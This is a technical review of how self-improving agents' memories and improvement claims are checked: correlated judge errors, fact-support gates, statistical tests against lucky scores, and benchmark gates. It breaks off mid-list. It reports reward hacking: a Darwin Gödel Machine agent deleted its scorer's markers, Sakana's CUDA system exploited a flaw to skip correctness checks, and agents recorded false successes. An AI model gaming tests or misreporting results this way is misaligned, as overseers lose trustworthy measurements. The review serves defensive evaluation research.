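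Language models probably share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When models graded one another, each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so the Self-Confirmation Trap can occur with two models as well as with one.

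In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much errors overlap among models judging which of two responses is better. They used the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 when two judges err independently and 1 when they always err together. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those three were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, about 60% of one judge's mistakes are also another's.

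To see what this could do to EDV, let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the two reviewers pass false lessons, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those mistakes. Both pass a false lesson with probability

$$ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With $a=0.40$ and $b=0.32$, this equals $0.128+0.229\rho$. The table applies it, keeping recall at 82% and the share of correct candidates at 80%.

| Overlap between the reviewers' mistakes | False lessons rejected | Contamination among admitted lessons |
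|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3.8% |
| Correlation 0.21, as among small open-weight judges | 82% | 5.1% |
| Correlation 0.56, as among the three leading judges | 74% | 7.2% |
| A misses everything that B misses | 68% | 8.9% |

In the last row, the second reviewer catches no false lessons that B alone would let through. The middle rows are rough guides. The formula needs the correlation on false lessons only, but Hossain and colleagues measured it over all of a judge's mistakes, on a different kind of task. Still, these rows give some reason to treat 88% as a favourable result that another pair of models might not repeat.

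Using reviewers from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same one. Using another type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a decision model, which is a cheaper and faster kind of judge. It finds that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

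A difference in capability seems to help more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time, and if both reviewers must approve a lesson, a reviewer that often errs will block many correct ones. Adding the small judges to the three leading models also didn't reliably improve the majority vote. On one set of questions the mixed group scored 91.5%, against 93.3% for the leading models alone, and on the other it scored 71.3%, against 68.0%.

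A vote of eight to two among ten judges therefore deserves less confidence than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would carry the same statistical information as a group of $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and three with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much as 1.4. These figures don't predict how often the majority will be right. A log entry showing that the airline refused the certificate is better evidence than several more votes from correlated judges.

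### What better lessons did for later agents

A memory with fewer false lessons should lead to better work, and Zhu and colleagues tested this most directly by changing individual lessons. They took cases where the memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was a trap. An agent then did the task with the lesson as stored, with it removed, and with its false part corrected. There were 60 runs of each kind, and the people judging them didn't know which kind they were looking at.

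| The false lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Left as stored | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The false lessons here came from agents' own mistaken attempts, whereas the web-browsing experiments on bad advice used wrong lessons that people or another model wrote for the experiments. This is therefore more direct evidence that false successes harm later work. The evidence is still limited to selected cases from one domain, and the 60 runs include an unknown number of repeats of the same tasks. The agent made the error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the lesson made an existing weakness worse.

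Correcting a lesson worked better than deleting it, by ten points on both measures. This is a reason to let the gate send lessons back for correction as well as accept or reject them. When a reviewer finds that a lesson is wrong and the evidence shows what is right, the corrected version is worth submitting as a new candidate.

EDV also scores better on the benchmarks. In most of the experiments, agents repeated the tasks used to build the memory, which makes reuse easy. For a harder test on τ²-bench, Zhu and colleagues built the memory from half the tasks and tested on the other half. The table includes ReasoningBank, the lesson memory described earlier, both in its usual form and in a version that makes several attempts at each task.

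| Memory | Retail, tasks seen before | Retail, new tasks | Average of three domains, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 83.3% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, several attempts | 86.0% | 85.0% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 88.6% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Most of EDV's gain carried over to new tasks in the same simulated shop or airline, under the same rules. This doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a new business with different rules.

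Little of the gain came from the review. Most of it seems to have come from making four attempts and having a separate model compare them. With the review switched off, EDV still scored 87.1% on the Retail tasks seen before, so reviewing added 1.5 points. Adding a similar two-model review to the several-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its score from 86.0% to 86.4%. The paper gives no margin of error for either increase.

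Using different models had a similarly small effect. When one model filled all the roles, in separate conversations, the scores ranged from 86.6% to 87.1%, which is 1.5 to 2 points below the mixed version. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of which model did which job.

The review could greatly reduce contamination while raising scores only slightly, because an agent that already succeeds on 82% of tasks has little room to improve and most false lessons never come up on a given task. It added about 6% to the tokens that EDV used to build its memory, since the four attempts used most of them. A team that already makes several attempts per task therefore has little reason to skip the review. If a team makes only one, most of the added tokens would go to the extra attempts.

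The memory in these experiments was also frozen before testing. EDV's reviewers never had to handle thousands of later additions, or lessons that contradict one another.

### Checking a fact against its source

Reviewing a fact is simpler than reviewing a lesson, because a fact usually comes from a particular passage in a conversation, document or tool output that the agent has read. Language models sometimes record facts incorrectly even when they have the text, for example by writing 2015 as a graduation year when the text says 2012. Such an error is hard to spot later because the wrong year looks as relevant and as recent as the right one.

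Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, check for this at the moment of writing. Their gate gives a model the candidate fact and the source text, and asks for a rating of how well the text supports the fact. A rating of 1 means full support, 0 means that the text contradicts the fact, and 0.5 means that it is unclear. The gate asks $K$ times and averages the ratings $s_1,\dots,s_K$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k.$$

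The recommended setting is $K=5$, and a fact enters the memory if its ratings average 0.7 or above. For example, a fact rated 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would be stored because its average is 0.8.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on statements they knew to be true or false. They took true statements from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For example, they changed "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" to say that she moved from Germany. They also built a synthetic set from five short texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft log. Half of the candidates in each set were false, so the contamination rate without a gate was 50%. The last column in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

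| Source | Contamination with the gate | Correct facts admitted | False facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations (50 pairs) | 34.1% | 58% | about 70% |
| MSC conversations (41 pairs) | 36.7% | 93% | about 46% |
| Synthetic texts (1,000 pairs) | 1.2% | 100% | about 99% |

The two conversation sets end up with similar contamination for different reasons. On MSC, the gate kept nearly all the correct facts but let through more than half of the false ones. On LoCoMo, it stopped more false facts but rejected 42% of the correct ones. Zhang and Li explain that LoCoMo's facts are often only implied or spread over many turns, while the gate requires explicit support. Other models had lower contamination, about 19% on LoCoMo in the best cases, but none admitted more than 68% of that set's correct facts.

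The 1.2% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because the texts were short and clear, and some of the false facts contained a clause that openly contradicted the rest. Zhang and Li call the figure close to an upper bound.

The conversation results may also overstate how well the gate works. Before testing it, the researchers put the correct version of every fact into the memory, which the gate used when rating new candidates. The gate therefore had the right answer available when it rated "Caroline moved from Germany". In a real memory, the false version might arrive first, and the gate could then judge the correction against it, much as an agreement gate does once most of a store is false.

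Asking the model five times makes little difference. On the synthetic texts, going from one rating to ten lowered contamination from 6.9% to 5.6% with the main model, Qwen2.5-32B, and a threshold that varied with how full the memory was. A fixed threshold of 0.7, with five ratings, brought it down to 1.2%. Repeated ratings average out random variation in a model's answers, but a model that misreads a sentence will probably misread it all five times, because the five reviewers are the same model and share the same blind spots.

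Five ratings take only about a third of a second per fact. A faster version asks a single question, reads the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and takes less than 30 milliseconds. It matched or beat the slower version on the synthetic texts but did worse on LoCoMo with every model, so it suits clean documents and tool outputs better than conversations.

More fundamentally, the gate checks only whether the source supports a statement. If the log of the contact-form task contains "Contact saved", the statement "Ana Ruiz is in the contact database" is fully supported and passes, even though the database never received her details. A stronger model would pass it with more confidence. If one log in ten records the wrong result, even a perfect support check would admit every statement faithfully copied from those logs, and around a tenth of the statements about results would be false.

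This kind of gate should come after the checks on the action and the end state. A database query first establishes that the contact exists, and the support check then catches a misspelt name or a wrong digit in the record. Zhang and Li warn against treating facts as verified just because they passed the gate.

### Where to put the review

A harness can check a record when an agent writes it, or check the answer of a later agent that has used the record. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) compares checks at both points. The Vestrum system improves an existing harness by studying failed runs, trying changes to individual components and keeping the changes that help. It could put a check anywhere, so its records of these changes show which placements worked.

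AMA-Bench is a benchmark of questions about long logs of agents using tools. The agent being tested reads each log in pieces, takes notes and answers from the notes. Vestrum kept a check that compares each note, as the agent writes it, with the piece of log it came from. In development, the check examined 18 notes and repaired 17.

That repair rate is strikingly high, but it comes from only 18 notes. Nearly all of them may have needed repair, since GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, wrote them. Or the checker may have repaired notes that didn't need it. Parashar and colleagues don't report how many of the 17 repairs were correct, and they didn't test the finished system without this check.

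The auditors that checked finished answers did worse. On AMA-Bench, one auditor reread the raw logs for every answer, with instructions to trust the logs over the draft. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, fixing five and breaking nine, although only about 30% of the answers had been fully correct beforehand. On LoCoMo, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct draft with a reply that the evidence didn't settle the question.

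A narrower auditor, which checked only answers to questions about counts and states and kept the draft unless the log contradicted it, did better. It changed 12 answers, correcting six and making four wrong. Vestrum's final design replaced it with a check of the notes, without a direct comparison of the two.

There are sensible reasons for early checks to work better. When an agent writes a note, the auditor only has to compare it with one short passage. When the agent gives a final answer, the auditor has to review a whole log and more or less answer the question again. Repairing a note also helps with every later question that uses it, whereas correcting an answer helps only once. For the same reason, a bad repair to a note does more damage than a bad edit to one answer.

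Some of the evidence favors the auditors. When Parashar and colleagues scored whole runs on two LoCoMo conversations, the version with two answer auditors reached 82.2%, compared with 80.3% for the version they kept. They give more weight to the counts of improved and worsened answers, because these compare the same question with and without the auditor, while whole-run scores also reflect other differences between the versions. That is reasonable, but the counts are small (two improved and six worsened in one comparison, five and nine in the other), so chance could explain a good part of the pattern.

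Unlike EDV's reviewers, those auditors could also rewrite records. A reviewer that can only accept or reject may discard a correct record but can't turn it into a false one. If a gate allows repairs, it should treat the repaired record as a new candidate and check it against the source again.

For lessons that state a general rule, Vestrum found a check that goes beyond reading the lesson. In UltraHorizon, a benchmark in which agents work out the hidden rules of a simulated world, the harness holds back a proposed rule and replays every relevant observation from the log against it. If any observation contradicts the rule, the agent must reconsider, up to three times. When Parashar and colleagues switched off the replay in one of the benchmark's three environments, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100, with a drop in all three repetitions. In a similar test on LoCoMo, removing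 the harness's checks on claims during evidence merging lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%.

The same idea would suit the lesson about travel certificates. Before storing "certificates can pay for flight changes", a harness could search the logs for every attempt to pay for a change with a certificate and check how the airline responded. This would test the lesson against more than the attempts that produced it, but it still doesn't run the task again, and it can't help if nobody has tried the action before.

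A replay check can also reject every rule an agent proposes. In an early version that Vestrum tried, the agent had no help and settled on a rule in only two of six episodes, because it couldn't write one that the gate would accept. The number rose to five of six when the harness added organised tables of the observations. The agent needed this better evidence to find the right rule, since the gate could only identify wrong ones.

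## Confirming that a measured improvement is not chance

Some agents change a program, run it, and keep the change if the score rises. They store the result so that other agents can start from the new version. The recorded improvement can be false even if the agent ran the experiment honestly and copied the score correctly, because the score depends partly on chance.

Suppose an agent is trying to improve the training of a small language model. Training starts from random numbers and usually reads the data in a random order. A random seed determines both, so the same code gives a slightly different score with another seed. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, about two thirds of them fall within 0.002 of their average. A change that does nothing will still look like an improvement about half the time.

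### The best of many useless changes

Suppose agents try 100 changes, once each, and none has any effect. The scores then differ only by chance, and the highest is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the agents would record the highest-scoring change as a gain of about 0.005.

If someone reruns the winner with new seeds, the average gain is zero, because the original 0.005 came from picking the luckiest run. Even when a winning change really helps, its recorded gain tends to be larger than its true gain.

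In practice, agents often try changes one after another and keep whatever beats the best score so far. The log then looks like steady progress. If nothing has any effect, each of the first $k$ measurements is equally likely to be the highest, so measurement $k$ sets a new record with probability $1/k$. After one measurement of the original program, 100 useless changes produce on average

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{101}\approx 4.2$$

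accepted "improvements". A model can easily write an explanation for each, and the shared memory then holds about four false lessons.

A stored score inflated by chance also blocks real improvements. If the current best program's stored score is 0.005 too high, a change that truly improves the program by 0.003 will beat that score in a single run only 16% of the time. The agents will probably record the change as a failure.

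When groups of agents run thousands of experiments, chance alone can make a useless change look like a large improvement. Autoresearch, a short program by Andrej Karpathy, lets one agent improve a training script, and autoresearch@home links many such agents. *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* (Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing) reports that over 80 agents ran more than 2,300 experiments in four days. If none of 2,300 changes had any effect, random variation would still make the best one look about 3.5 standard deviations better than the baseline.

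The same article reports that the original single-agent version made 29 improvements in 276 experiments. Chance alone would produce only about five new records in that many tries, so it is unlikely to explain all 29. It could still explain many of them, because each real gain sets a new starting point that later lucky runs can beat.

### Fresh runs of both versions

The remedy is to use the first score only for choosing a candidate. The agent then runs the old and new versions with three fresh seeds each and compares the two averages. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.002, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

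$$0.002\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}\approx 0.0016.$$

A useless change will show a gain of more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. A one-sided 5% test therefore requires a gain of about 0.0027, and a useless change that scored best of the 100 by luck has a 95% chance of failing it.

The old version needs fresh runs because its stored score may be lucky too. The winning score has to stay out of the comparison, since averaging it with three fresh runs would add about 0.00125 of luck. The multiplier 1.645 is valid only if the agent already knows the noise level from many earlier runs. If the six new runs are its only evidence, the multiplier is 2.13 and the required gain rises to about 0.0035. Fresh seeds won't expose a gain that comes from a flaw in the scorer, because the flaw affects every seed.

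Three runs of each version are enough to reject most flukes but often miss small real gains. A change with a true gain of 0.002 passes only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 13 runs of each version, and reaching 80% for a true gain of 0.001 takes about 50. Running both versions on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, because any random variation they share cancels out in the comparison.

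The same problem arises when the stored record is a modified agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyses 60,000 trajectories from three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run of a new agent would have to score about 3.5 points higher than one run of the old agent to pass a 5% significance test. According to the paper, published gains of two or three points may be noise.

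### An error budget for repeated tests

A 5% test limits the risk of a single decision. If agents submit 200 useless candidates to it, about ten will pass.

Many of the records in memory can be false even when some candidates are real improvements. Suppose one candidate in 20 is a real improvement, and the test admits 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest. By the contamination formula given earlier, 54% of the admitted records are false.

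An error budget limits the risk over the whole series of tests. The simplest method is to divide it equally among the tests. The table continues the example, with 200 useless candidates and three fresh runs of each version.

| Plan | Error allowed per test | Measured gain required | True gain that passes 80% of the time | False records expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every candidate at 5% | 5% | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 10 |
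| Split 5% over all 200 | 0.025% | 0.0057 | 0.0071 | 0.05 |
| Run each once, then split 5% over the best ten | 0.5% | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.05 |

With the budget split over all 200, agents would need about 14 runs of each version to bring the required gain down to 0.0027. Testing only the best ten takes far fewer runs, but the screening discards some real improvements. A change that truly gains 0.003 has about a 44% chance of reaching the top ten on one run.

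Equal shares work only if the agents know in advance how many tests they will run. If they don't, they can give test number $k$ the share

$$\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the total budget. With a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. By the hundredth test, however, the share is about one in 200,000, and three runs of each version would have to show a gain of 0.0072. Agents that spend their early tests on poor ideas may be almost unable to accept a good one later.

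Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a gate of this kind for self-modifying systems. It accepts a statistical test where the original Gödel Machine required a proof. The procedure is:

1. Screen candidates in any way, using development data.
2. Choose one, then freeze it along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Open a numbered test and reserve its share of the budget before seeing any results.
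4. Collect fresh evidence, and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Record the outcome. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, and a restart doesn't reset the numbering.

If each test is valid, the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most $\delta$. The proof adds up the tests' error probabilities, so it doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because each new candidate depends on the outcomes of earlier ones. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the gate will find improvements, since a gate that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

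Wu and colleagues tested gates on a program that estimates areas under curves, for which they could calculate the true score of every setting. In one set of 2,000 simulated searches, the system adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of the searches, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. That count includes changes with no effect, so some of them were probably harmless. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the full gate on a trained image model, with two tests, one passed and one failed. This shows that the procedure runs, but not that the error limit holds over a long search.

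The paper also distinguishes showing that one trained model is better than another, which requires new test examples, from showing that a training method is better, which requires new training runs. Agents can easily confuse the two. Lessons in a shared memory, such as "a smaller batch size helps", are usually about the method, so extra test examples for the same trained model can't confirm them.

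### Checking after every result

Running a fixed number of comparisons can be wasteful when the answer is clear early. But if an agent checks an ordinary test after every result and stops as soon as it passes, the chance of a false positive rises well above the stated 5%. A test based on e-values lets the agent check after every result while keeping that chance within the stated limit.

The test tracks the money of an imaginary bettor who starts with \$1 and stakes half of the current amount on the new version in each comparison. If only the new version solves the sampled task, the money grows by half. If only the old version solves it, the money halves. Otherwise it stays the same. When the new version is no better, the bet is fair at best, so the average amount never rises above \$1 and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most one in 20. Reaching \$20 is therefore a valid 5% test, however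 often the agent checks the total.

Eight straight wins bring the total to about \$25.60, which passes. With one loss, the bettor needs ten wins. For a budget share of 0.025%, the target is \$4,000, which takes 21 straight wins. That target is 200 times higher but takes less than three times as many wins. The agent has to fix the size of each bet before seeing the result.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* uses e-values to limit the chance of even one false adoption. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that this limit makes a gate too cautious. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm, which is close to limiting the contamination rate.

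TRUST makes its tests more lenient as it accepts more updates, because one mistake is a smaller share of a larger number of acceptances. If a 10% error budget is spread evenly over 20 rounds, the first test uses a significance level of 0.5%, and a test after four acceptances uses 2.5%. A language model can also move some of the budget towards candidates that look promising, but only before their tests begin.

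Gao, Qi and Cui tested TRUST on three benchmarks with two models. With a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no improvement. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%, and the agents' scores rose by an average of 24.84 percentage points, the largest gain of any gate compared.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. TRUST tolerates small losses, so with a tolerance of one point, ten accepted updates could each lower the score by 0.9 points without any counting as a failure. In the experiments, the largest drop during a search averaged 0.047 points, so losses didn't build up this way. TRUST also reuses a pool of test tasks, and the guarantee holds only if the reuse inflates later scores by no more than an assumed amount. The results come from a single preprint.

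When a memory holds many separate records, limiting the share that are false seems more sensible. If all the agents build on a single program, one harmful update affects them all, so a stricter limit is easier to justify.

### AutoScientists and the second seed

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a research team of this second kind. By default, three analysts propose experiments and six agents run them. The shared memory includes a champion (the best program so far), a log of every experiment, a discussion forum and registries of dead ends. Since every agent builds on the champion, promoting a program that scored well by luck corrupts all later comparisons. Gao et al. call this problem "champion pollution".

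The gate compares a candidate's score in one run with the champion's. Let $\Delta$ be the gain and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds.

- If $\Delta>2\sigma$, the candidate becomes the champion.
- If $0<\Delta\le2\sigma$, the agent runs it again with a second seed and promotes it only if both runs beat the champion.
- If $\Delta\le0$, the agent discards it.

The system estimates $\sigma$ from these reruns once it has three pairs, and stops updating the estimate after five. This takes no extra experiments, but with only five pairs, the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

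The rule is also laxer than it sounds. The luckiest of 100 useless changes has an apparent gain of about $2.5\sigma$, so it would become champion without a second run. If the champion's stored score is accurate, a useless change has a 2.3% chance of clearing $2\sigma$ outright and a 47.7% chance of getting a second run, which it then passes half the time. Its total chance of promotion is

$$0.023+0.477\times0.5\approx0.26.$$

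Accepting every higher score would promote about half of useless changes, so the gate roughly halves the number of mistakes. The champion's stored score will often be somewhat too high by chance, which makes the gate stricter. If that score is $1\sigma$ too high, the chance of promoting a useless change falls to about 3%, but real improvements are also less likely to pass. Rerunning the champion alongside each finalist, and requiring a second seed even for large gains, would address both problems.

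The main test of the gate was a language-model training task, scored in bits per byte, where lower is better. Starting from the same champion at 0.9777, AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while Autoresearch accepted none in 100. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting champion against the noise level, so six is a fairer count of new ideas. The total gain is nearly seven standard deviations, with $\sigma$ at about 0.0007, which is too large to come from one lucky run.

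The individual steps are less certain. In a separate run from the original code, the team accepted seven changes. The two largest gained 0.0090 and 0.0036, but three gained only 0.0004 to 0.0006, less than one standard deviation. With three fresh seeds for each version, a change would need to gain about 0.0009 to pass the 5% test. Those three changes may well help, but the memory should mark them as unconfirmed. Instead, the list of accepted changes explains why each one worked.

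Noise can also make a real improvement look like a failure. A change that is truly $1\sigma$ better than the champion has a 16% chance of losing if it is run only once, or 50% if the champion's score is $1\sigma$ too high. Once a team has recorded a range of settings as a dead end, an analyst must explain what is different before proposing anything in that range, so one unlucky seed can keep other agents from trying a good idea.

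Results also vary between whole searches, which weakens the comparison with Autoresearch. Three independent AutoScientists runs from the original code ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The paper compares the 0.9777 run with a single Autoresearch run that reached 0.9790 in 50 experiments. The 0.9795 run did worse than the Autoresearch run, even with 64 experiments. AutoScientists may have a real advantage from this starting point, but these runs don't establish it.

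### Measuring the baseline under the same rule

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs of agents built on 18 models. The agents had to train a small GPT model to a loss of 3.28 (a measure of prediction error) in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training program on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect says that chance alone would produce such an average about one time in a thousand.

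The company fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had exploited their freedom to choose it. The one-in-a-thousand risk still applies to each claim separately, so 200 claims that narrowly missed the real target would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false record.

The public leaderboard lists the starting program at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter rule. Clearing a stricter margin can take more steps, so both figures may be correct. Old and new results therefore need the same test. Kimi K2.7's best result was 3,240 steps, which is 50 fewer than the remeasured baseline but only ten fewer than the listed one. Mixing results from the two rules in a shared memory would misstate how much the agent had achieved.

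The noise estimate in the agents' instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents switched to comparing programs on a shared seed.

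Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used all eight only when the result seemed to justify it. They also revisited ideas that had failed earlier. Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one seed, or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling errors. A registry of failed ideas should therefore record how many seeds each idea was tested on and whether the program ran properly.

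The model ranking needs the same caution. Two runs of the same model in the same harness ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the gap between many neighbours in the table. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so many of the published results benefited from selection.

### What to store with a score

Organon, an agent from Huawei, searches for better programs and revises its own search methods. Its sub-agents, called workers, each write a candidate program and a report on what they changed. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Organon* how the agent began storing every report with its measured score while working on a programming-contest problem. Later workers could then tell real gains from ideas that only sounded good. Organon often did the same on other tasks, but it developed this practice itself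 rather than following a built-in rule.

A score is useful here only if it is reliable. On ConvDiv, a task that involved speeding up GPU code, evaluations of a program varied by about 5% in either direction. The agent therefore started ranking programs by their average over repeated measurements, and it adopted similar rankings on four other tasks out of 21. On a sliding puzzle, it had discarded a candidate that missed the cutoff by only 0.1%, so it started keeping every candidate within 1.5% of it.

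Ahmed and colleagues measured the best GPU programs again after the search. The figures are speedups over standard PyTorch code.

| Task | Best score recorded during the search | Score when measured again |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 3.29× | 3.34× |
| LayerNorm | 19.35× | 18.70× |
| ConvDiv | 5.93× | 5.58× |
| ConvMax | 3.20× | 2.29× |

Three of the four scores fell, as expected after picking the best of many noisy measurements. The ConvMax score fell by 28%, to below the 2.75× of a rival system, EvoX. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the final measurements ran on a cloud service and a change in conditions could also have affected the speeds.

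A shared memory should replace the winning candidate's search score with its fresh measurements. The record should also include the score on each seed, the old version's scores under the same rule, and the number of candidates the agents tried. A later agent has no reason to doubt a record that contains only "gain of 0.005", but if the record adds "best of 100, one run", the agent can see that luck alone would produce that gain.

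## Using benchmarks to decide what is kept

Besides flaws in the scorer, fresh seeds also miss a gain that holds only on the particular test tasks.

Many self-improving agents use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scorer, as their admission gate. They try each proposed change on the tasks and keep it if the score rises. A sound version of this procedure needs three separate sets of tasks:

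1. The agent works on training tasks, studies its failures there and proposes a change.
2. The gate runs the changed agent on selection tasks (also called validation tasks), whose content the agent never sees. It keeps the change if the score beats that of the current version.
3. After the search ends, the developers run the surviving version on test tasks and report that score. No earlier decision may depend on it.

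*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a skill, which here means a short document of instructions that the harness adds to the agent's prompt. One model does the tasks, and another reads the logs and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. The gate accepts the edited document only if its selection score is higher, and rejects ties. A failed idea is useful in memory as long as it is labelled as a failure. Rejected edits go onto a list with the drop in score they caused, and the editing model reads the list before proposing more during the same pass through the training tasks.

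With GPT-5.5 in plain chat, SkillOpt raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. The finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits. Removing the list of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks. The main component tests leave the gate switched on, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the gate. On one benchmark with 140 selection tasks, the gate accepts an edit for a single extra success (0.7 points), which can easily happen by chance. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out that the gate also keeps whatever the scorer rewards, including harmful edits if the objective is malicious.

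The same test can cover a whole memory. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. After each round of learning, the harness tests the agent on validation tasks and restores the old memory if the pass rate has fallen by more than five points since the previous round. This catches records that do harm only in combination. But three rounds that each lost four points would all pass, for a total loss of 12 points. Comparing each round with the best one so far would prevent that.

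The system also replaces the agent's own report of success with the evaluator's verdict before writing any lesson. In one experiment, this kept 12 of 24 failed attempts from producing records marked "verified".

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The agent must not be able to edit the scorer, because editing it can be an easier way to get a high score than doing the task well. Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers its scorer relied on. Letting the agent read the scorer's code is also risky, because the agent can see what the scorer doesn't check. An agent may also find a flaw by chance without reading the code, if it tries enough variations and keeps the ones that score best.

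This happened to the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, presented a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. It works as follows:

- Language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into CUDA, the language for Nvidia's chips.
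- The harness runs the new kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's.
- Models propose faster versions, and the harness checks and times them.
- Working kernels enter an "innovation archive". When a new task arrives, the system searches the archive for related kernels and adds them to the prompt as examples.

On KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks, the researchers reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. They also released over 17,000 kernels from the archive, which they described as verified.

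Outside users soon tried the kernels. According to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted, Sakana had claimed speed-ups of up to 100 times, but one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, traced the problem to a subtle error in the code.

Sakana issued a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let a kernel avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. The company knew about this kind of cheating before the announcement, because it had already thrown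 out some early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

The archive could have spread scoring errors from one task to others. During optimisation, the prompt includes up to five kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the archive search favours high-performing kernels. A kernel that skips the calculation but passes as correct has an excellent recorded speed, so the system would readily choose it as an example for later tasks. Lange and colleagues later counted flawed tasks rather than false kernels, so the share of false kernels in the archive is unknown.

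### What robust-kbench changed

The revised work appeared in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues), and Sakana AI's page for the original announcement now carries its abstract. The researchers ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. They then removed every task with a known flaw, nearly 90 of them, and the average fell to 1.49. (A Nikkei Asia headline carried by Techmeme had the company's chief executive expecting real gains of 10% to 100%, which fits.)

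Three kinds of flaw account for most of the removals:

- The correct output is always close to zero. The check allows for small rounding errors, so a wrong answer that is also close to zero can pass.
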